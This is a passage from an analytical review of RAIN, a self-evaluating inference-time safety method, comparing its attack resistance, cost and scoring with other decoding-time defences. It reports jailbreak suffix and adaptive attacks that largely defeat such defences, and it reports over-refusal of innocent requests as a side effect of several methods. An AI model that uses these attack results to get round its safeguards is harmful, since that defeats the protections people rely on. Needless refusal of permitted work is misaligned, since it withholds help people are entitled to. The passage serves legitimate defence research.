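| Fitted | Vicuna 7B | 86% | 72% | 14 points |
| Fitted | Vicuna 13B | 83% | 38% | 45 points |
| Fitted | Vicuna 33B | 94% | 19% | 75 points |
| Shared | Vicuna 7B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Shared | Vicuna 13B | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Shared | Vicuna 33B | 34% | 10% | 24 points |

Li and colleagues describe the shared suffix as a transferred attack, but only the Vicuna 33B result tests transfer to a new model. The search for the suffix used the other two models, which is presumably why it worked so much better on them.

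Against adversarial suffixes fitted to the model, RAIN cut the attack success rate by 14 percentage points on the 7B model and by 75 on the 33B model. RAIN's benefit also grew with model size on the HH dataset, but much less. Even with RAIN, the attack still succeeded nearly three times in four on the 7B model.

In an ablation on LLaMA-2-chat 13B, Li and colleagues removed three parts of RAIN to measure what each contributed. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against the full method. The rate rose to 22% without the similarity update, to 25% when they also removed dynamic node addition, and to 27% when they also removed the exploration bonus.

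The three refinements together thus contribute 8 points. The basic search reaches 27% without them, but there is no figure for LLaMA-2-chat 13B without RAIN, so we can't calculate how much the basic search contributes. It produced most of the benefit if the undefended rate was near Vicuna 13B's 83%, but only half if the rate was 35%. The refinements were also removed cumulatively, so a different order might have divided the 8 points differently. Unless the test used many prompts, chance could explain steps of two or three points.

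A more basic limit of all these attacks is that the search fitted their suffixes to the undefended model, not to RAIN's process of sampling alternatives and checking them. Li and colleagues explicitly disclaim robustness to adaptive attacks, meaning those designed against a particular defence, which they considered outside the paper's scope. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

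*DIESEL* (2024), a paper by other researchers, re-tested RAIN on AdvBench. It proposes a competing method, so its authors had no incentive to favor RAIN. On Vicuna 7B, RAIN reduced the success rate of the same kind of suffix attack from 90% to 76%, which is close to the original result and again a fall of 14 points. RAIN did better against AutoDAN, another automated attack, reducing its success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 36%.

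A stronger attack largely defeated RAIN. With RAIN in place, the attack's success rate fell only from 91% to 88% on Vicuna 7B, from 93% to 92% on Llama 3 8B and from 88% to 78% on Mistral 7B. The attack is called "Adaptive", but *DIESEL* does not describe any tailoring to RAIN, so an attack designed against RAIN might succeed more often. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size at which Li and colleagues found that RAIN gave the least protection. Neither paper tests RAIN against the stronger attack on a larger model such as Vicuna 33B.

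## What RAIN costs and how it compares with other methods

On the HH prompts, RAIN took 4.36 times as long as vanilla inference with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times as long with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times as long with LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues call this overhead acceptable. They give no token counts, and no timings for adversarial prompts or for the smaller models in their other experiments.

The RAIN paper notes that the overhead shrinks as models become safer. A likely reason is that each search ends early once its leading candidate has a high enough value. If so, RAIN should run more slowly under attack, when more of the candidates are harmful. It could also be slow on small models. If a model always picks option A during self-evaluation, it scores every text 0, so with a positive value threshold each search would run to its maximum number of passes.

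### Where the time goes

Vanilla inference generates each token once, whereas RAIN samples several candidate token sets at the root and several more on every pass, then discards most of them. Each pass also includes two evaluation prompts, which take less compute because most of their text is input and the model only has to output A or B.

A ratio of 4 is surprisingly low for this much work. With four candidates at a time and three passes, the program would sample 16 token sets to commit one. A graphics processor can sample several continuations of the same text in parallel in little more time than one, which probably explains most of the difference. But the four rounds of sampling (one at the root and one per pass) must happen in sequence, and they alone would take about four times as long as vanilla inference. So either most searches ended after two or three passes, or the program saved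 time in some other way, such as by reusing the part of the tree below the committed token set. The slowdown could be much larger on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the parallel capacity.

Shorter answers could also lower the ratio. If RAIN's answers were half as long as the vanilla ones, a total time ratio of 4 would mean that RAIN took 8 times as long per token. This is only a possibility for RAIN, but Si and colleagues measured a similar effect with DoLa, a method that favours tokens whose scores rise between a model's earlier and later layers. DoLa raised the time per answer by about 20%, from 8.6 to 10.4 seconds, but its answers were 27% shorter, so its time per token rose by about 65%.

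### Against sampling 500 answers

Li and colleagues compared RAIN with best-of-N sampling, in which the model generated 500 complete answers to each prompt and then picked one itself.

Generating extra answers raised LLaMA 30B's harmlessness rate from 82.2% to 88.1%, well short of RAIN's 97.0%. Of the smaller models, LLaMA 7B stayed at 64.4% and LLaMA-2 7B rose by half a point to 81.7%.

Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling fails because the space of possible texts is immense. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because LLaMA 30B gives a harmless answer to most of these prompts on the first try. The judge is a more likely bottleneck. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt are harmless, and the judge is right with probability $a$ about each answer, whether harmless or harmful. An answer that the judge approves is then harmless with probability

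$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

The number of answers, N, does not appear in this formula. Once the judge has approved at least one answer, generating more doesn't help, because the judge approves more harmful answers along with the harmless ones. With the self-evaluation accuracies reported earlier, the formula gives 66% for LLaMA 7B and 82% for LLaMA-2 7B, close to the measured results. It gives 95% for LLaMA 30B, which is too high. The formula treats all prompts as equally risky, and prompts that nearly always draw harmful answers would bring the average down.

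The comparison therefore exaggerates how much time RAIN saves. Li and colleagues point out that generating 500 answers takes 500 times as long as generating one. But four answers might have done nearly as well, in about the same time as RAIN. They could also be generated in parallel, whereas RAIN's passes have to run in sequence. The comparison is still evidence of RAIN's quality on LLaMA 30B, since best-of-4 would be unlikely to do much better than best-of-500. RAIN's advantage there may come from averaging many verdicts.

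### What other researchers found

Xu and colleagues (2024) left RAIN out of a comparison of defences because it took too long to run. Si and colleagues also left it out in April 2026, when they excluded a category called "iterative rewrite", in which RAIN is the only method listed, for its "significantly higher inference time in our testing environment". They did test a method that took 2.2 times as long as vanilla inference, so RAIN was presumably slower than that. Neither group published a measured ratio for RAIN, so their decisions don't contradict the fourfold figure, but they suggest that other researchers found the slowdown harder to accept.

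In a table of slowdowns, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) list RAIN as taking 3.78 to 4.36 times as long as vanilla inference. They copied this range from the RAIN paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. They measured the other methods in the table themselves, on 8-billion-parameter models.

At least one other study besides *DIESEL* has run RAIN. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that developed RAIN, tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models. The tests used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 200 from the SafeRLHF dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge.

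| Attack success rate | Vanilla | RAIN | Best-of-N | Cascade reward sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, AdvBench | 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| LLaMA 7B, SafeRLHF | 96% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, AdvBench | 71% | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, SafeRLHF | 85% | 89% | 88% | 82% |

RAIN made little difference here, and Mistral did slightly worse on SafeRLHF with RAIN than with vanilla inference. Chance could explain both that difference and the three-point improvement on AdvBench. Training did no better on LLaMA 7B, where an RLHF version still complied with 95% of the AdvBench requests and a DPO version with 94%. The original RAIN paper also reports smaller gains in harmlessness with 7-billion-parameter models than with LLaMA 30B.

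RAIN did somewhat better on the HH prompts, where GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness together. It raised LLaMA 7B's average score from 5.26 to 5.84, about the same as best-of-N (5.80) but below cascade reward sampling (6.28).

### Search with a trained scorer

Cascade reward sampling is a reward-guided search method. Like RAIN, such methods steer a frozen model, but they get their judgements from a separately trained scorer, usually a reward model like the one in RLHF. They therefore still need human preference data, which RAIN avoids, though developers can often use an existing reward model.

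The methods differ in when they consult the scorer. ARGS does so for every candidate token. In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, it called the reward model 5,120 times to write a 128-token answer. Best-of-N sampling waits until each answer is complete. Cascade reward sampling works on short segments, and starts a new one when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where one phrase ends and another begins. The program then accepts the segment with probability

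$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\frac{r - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the text so far, $\tau$ is a target that rises as the answer gets longer, and $\beta$ sets the tolerance for rewards below the target. If the program rejects the segment, the model writes another. Like RAIN, the method can't revise a committed segment, but it doesn't build a tree or look ahead.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combines best-of-N sampling with tree search. It starts N answers, pauses after a fixed number of tokens, keeps the most promising ones and samples several continuations of each. It repeats this until the answers are complete.

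Li, Wang and colleagues timed these methods, though not RAIN, on a single graphics processor. Their best-of-N baseline generated 20 answers, so dividing its time by 20 gives a rough estimate of the time for one vanilla answer. The table gives the other times as multiples of that estimate.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 20 | 21 |
| TreeBoN | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 6.5 | 4.1 |

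RAIN's reported slowdown of about fourfold is at the low end of this range. The comparison is loose because RAIN's figures come from much larger models and a different program, but a slowdown of this size is not unusual for a method that searches during generation.

A method also has an advantage when the model that guided it scores the results. On LLaMA 7B, cascade reward sampling scored 8.30 and RAIN 7.56 under the reward model that had guided cascade reward sampling. When Li, Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with a different reward model, RAIN scored higher, at 4.50 to 3.89. On Mistral 7B, however, RAIN scored lower than cascade reward sampling under both reward models, and under the second it also scored below the vanilla model.

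### Can anyone score half an answer?

All these searches, including RAIN, depend on scores for unfinished text, which can be a poor guide. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, a reward model's score for the first third of an answer had little correlation with its score for the whole answer, even when the text stopped at a natural break. This is not very surprising, because reward models usually learn from complete answers.

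Li, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation for segments that end at natural breaks. They capped answers at 128 tokens, while Qiu and colleagues looked at longer ones, which may explain why their findings differ.

The choice of scorer made a large difference to TreeBoN. With an ordinary reward model guiding the tree, its answers won only 51% to 53% of comparisons with best-of-128 sampling, even though the two methods used the same amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues then used a scorer derived from a model trained with DPO:

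$$\sum_k w_k \log\frac{\pi^*(y_k)}{\pi(y_k)}$$

This adds up how much more likely each token $y_k$ is under the DPO-trained model $\pi^*$ than under the original model $\pi$, with weights $w_k$ that decrease along the answer. With this scorer, TreeBoN won 64% of comparisons for answers of up to 192 tokens, but only 51% at 768 tokens. So tree search did not help much by itself, and even the better scorer lost its advantage on long answers.

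RAIN could have the same weakness, though harmlessness may be easier to judge early than overall quality. Text that already contains instructions for a crime stays harmful whatever follows, while a dull opening can still lead to a good answer. But an innocent introduction can also lead into dangerous instructions, so a fragment judged "harmful" is probably judged more reliably than one judged "harmless". RAIN's lookahead helps only if it reaches those instructions. The RAIN paper reports one self-evaluation accuracy per model, without separating results by how much of the answer had been written, so the size of this problem is unknown.

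Li, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model judged partial answers more accurately than self-evaluation did. However, they used LLaMA 7B, whose self-evaluation was close to guessing in RAIN's own tests.

### Training the model to backtrack

A developer can also train a model to abandon an unsafe answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues train a model to produce a special token when its answer has become unsafe. The program then discards the text so far, and the model starts again. Reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback, from February 2026, also trains models to backtrack.

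This approach can undo a bad opening that RAIN would have kept. It also adds little computation on ordinary requests, because the model rewrites an answer only when something goes wrong, whereas RAIN searches before every token set. However, it requires training, and users may see an unsafe opening before it disappears unless the program delays showing the text.

### Borrowing judgement from another model

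AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant for models that have lost their safety training. Developers often fine-tune models for fields such as medicine or finance, which can make them much more willing to comply with harmful requests. AlignBeam uses a small aligned model to steer the start of each answer, without changing the fine-tuned model's weights.

By default, the program averages the two models' next-token probabilities for the first six tokens. The models may divide text into tokens differently, so the program first translates the small model's 50 most likely tokens into the other model's vocabulary. It generates three openings this way, uses the specialised model alone to finish each one, and uses a small judge to pick the safest answer.

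AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate of five models on AdvBench from 38% to 92%. For harmful requests hidden in longer, more elaborate prompts, the rate rose only from 19.5% to 21%. The small model's caution also carried over to innocent requests. On XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 6% to 40%.

AlignBeam takes about five times as long as vanilla inference (4.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the model). A faster version with one opening and no judge takes about twice as long as vanilla inference and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few tokens. When Chawla and colleagues removed the judge but kept all three openings, refusals on AdvBench rose slightly, from 94% to 98% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the model also refused more innocent requests. RAIN, by comparison, takes time to judge throughout the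 answer, including the parts where judging may matter less.

Chawla and colleagues object that RAIN needs the model it steers to have some sense of safety, "which is exactly what domain fine-tuning removes". They did not run RAIN to test this. Their evidence is that fine-tuned models refuse few harmful requests, but a model that seldom refuses might still recognise harm when asked about it. LLaMA 30B had no safety training, yet it judged its own answers well enough for RAIN to remove most of the harmful ones. The objection is more convincing for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Chawla and colleagues used, because models of that size were poor judges even before specialised training. Measuring self-evaluation accuracy before and after fine-tuning would show whether the objection is right.

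### Cheaper ways to steer a frozen model

Si and colleagues tested DoLa and ROSE, two methods that, like RAIN, work on the model's output. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt designed to elicit bad behaviour, then penalises the tokens that become likely under that prompt. The table gives refusal rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and includes a simpler alternative, the safety instructions from LLaMA 2's standard system prompt.

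| Model | Vanilla | DoLa (upper layers) | ROSE | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 91% | 83% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 92.5% | 70% | 97.5% |

DoLa changed little. ROSE improved truthfulness on all four models and cut the success rate of adversarial suffix attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 14%. But it took 2.2 times as long as vanilla inference and made both Llama 3.1 models less likely to refuse plain harmful requests. Si and colleagues suspect that the negative prompt doesn't elicit unsafe answers from these models, which would leave ROSE with nothing useful to penalise.

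The safety instructions did better than either method on every model and added no measurable time. But they increased refusals of innocent requests, from 9% to 23% on Mistral 7B, though only from 0% to 3% on Llama 3.1 70B. Such instructions are a difficult baseline for RAIN to beat, and Li and colleagues did not include one like it.

All four of these models had been trained to follow instructions. In Chawla and colleagues' tests on the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, a safety prompt lowered the refusal rate from 17% to 14%. Worked examples in the prompt greatly reduced harm in Chen and colleagues' LLaMA-2 experiment, so a pre-trained model may need those instead. RAIN is therefore easier to justify on large pre-trained models than on chat models, where a few sentences of instructions may achieve much of the same effect.

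### Checking before the answer

Another option is to have a separate guard model classify the request as safe or unsafe once, before the main model answers. Some recent guard models write out their reasoning first. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one, ARBITER, which argues both that a text is safe and that it is unsafe before deciding. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard without written reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) introduced LR-GUARD, which replaces the written reasoning with internal representations. It was 11 to 19 times faster than ARBITER, depending on how many prompts it processed at once.

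The compute needed for a guard that reads only the prompt doesn't grow with the length of the answer, while RAIN evaluates text at least twice per pass throughout the answer. But such a guard can't catch an answer that unexpectedly turns harmful, and it can only block a request, not find a better reply.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also address safety in those steps. *SAFEPATH* (2025) changes how the model's reasoning begins. On mathematics and science questions, this cut the running time of one 7-billion-parameter model by 12% and increased that of an 8-billion-parameter model by 6%. The method therefore adds little running time to ordinary work, but these measurements don't cover harmful requests, where the reasoning might run longer.

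### Training on RAIN's answers

Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the slowdown by generating answers with RAIN and then fine-tuning the model on them. The search would be needed only to produce the training data, and the fine-tuned model would run at normal speed. They left this for future work. Si and colleagues likewise suggest that the outputs of training-free methods could serve as examples of safe behaviour for fine-tuning.

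Developers already use simpler searches to produce training data. According to Qiu and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3 with rejection sampling, which keeps only the better of many sampled answers. RAIN's answers might make better data if its search finds harmless replies that independent sampling misses, and the LLaMA 30B results suggest it does.

Unlike RLAIF, RAIN needs no set of prompts or training run, but fine-tuning on its answers would require both. Fine-tuning could also make the judge's mistakes permanent, because training on harmful answers that the search let through would make the model more likely to produce such answers. A developer could reduce this risk by having a stronger model or human reviewers check the answers first, which is easier for a fixed training set than for live conversations.
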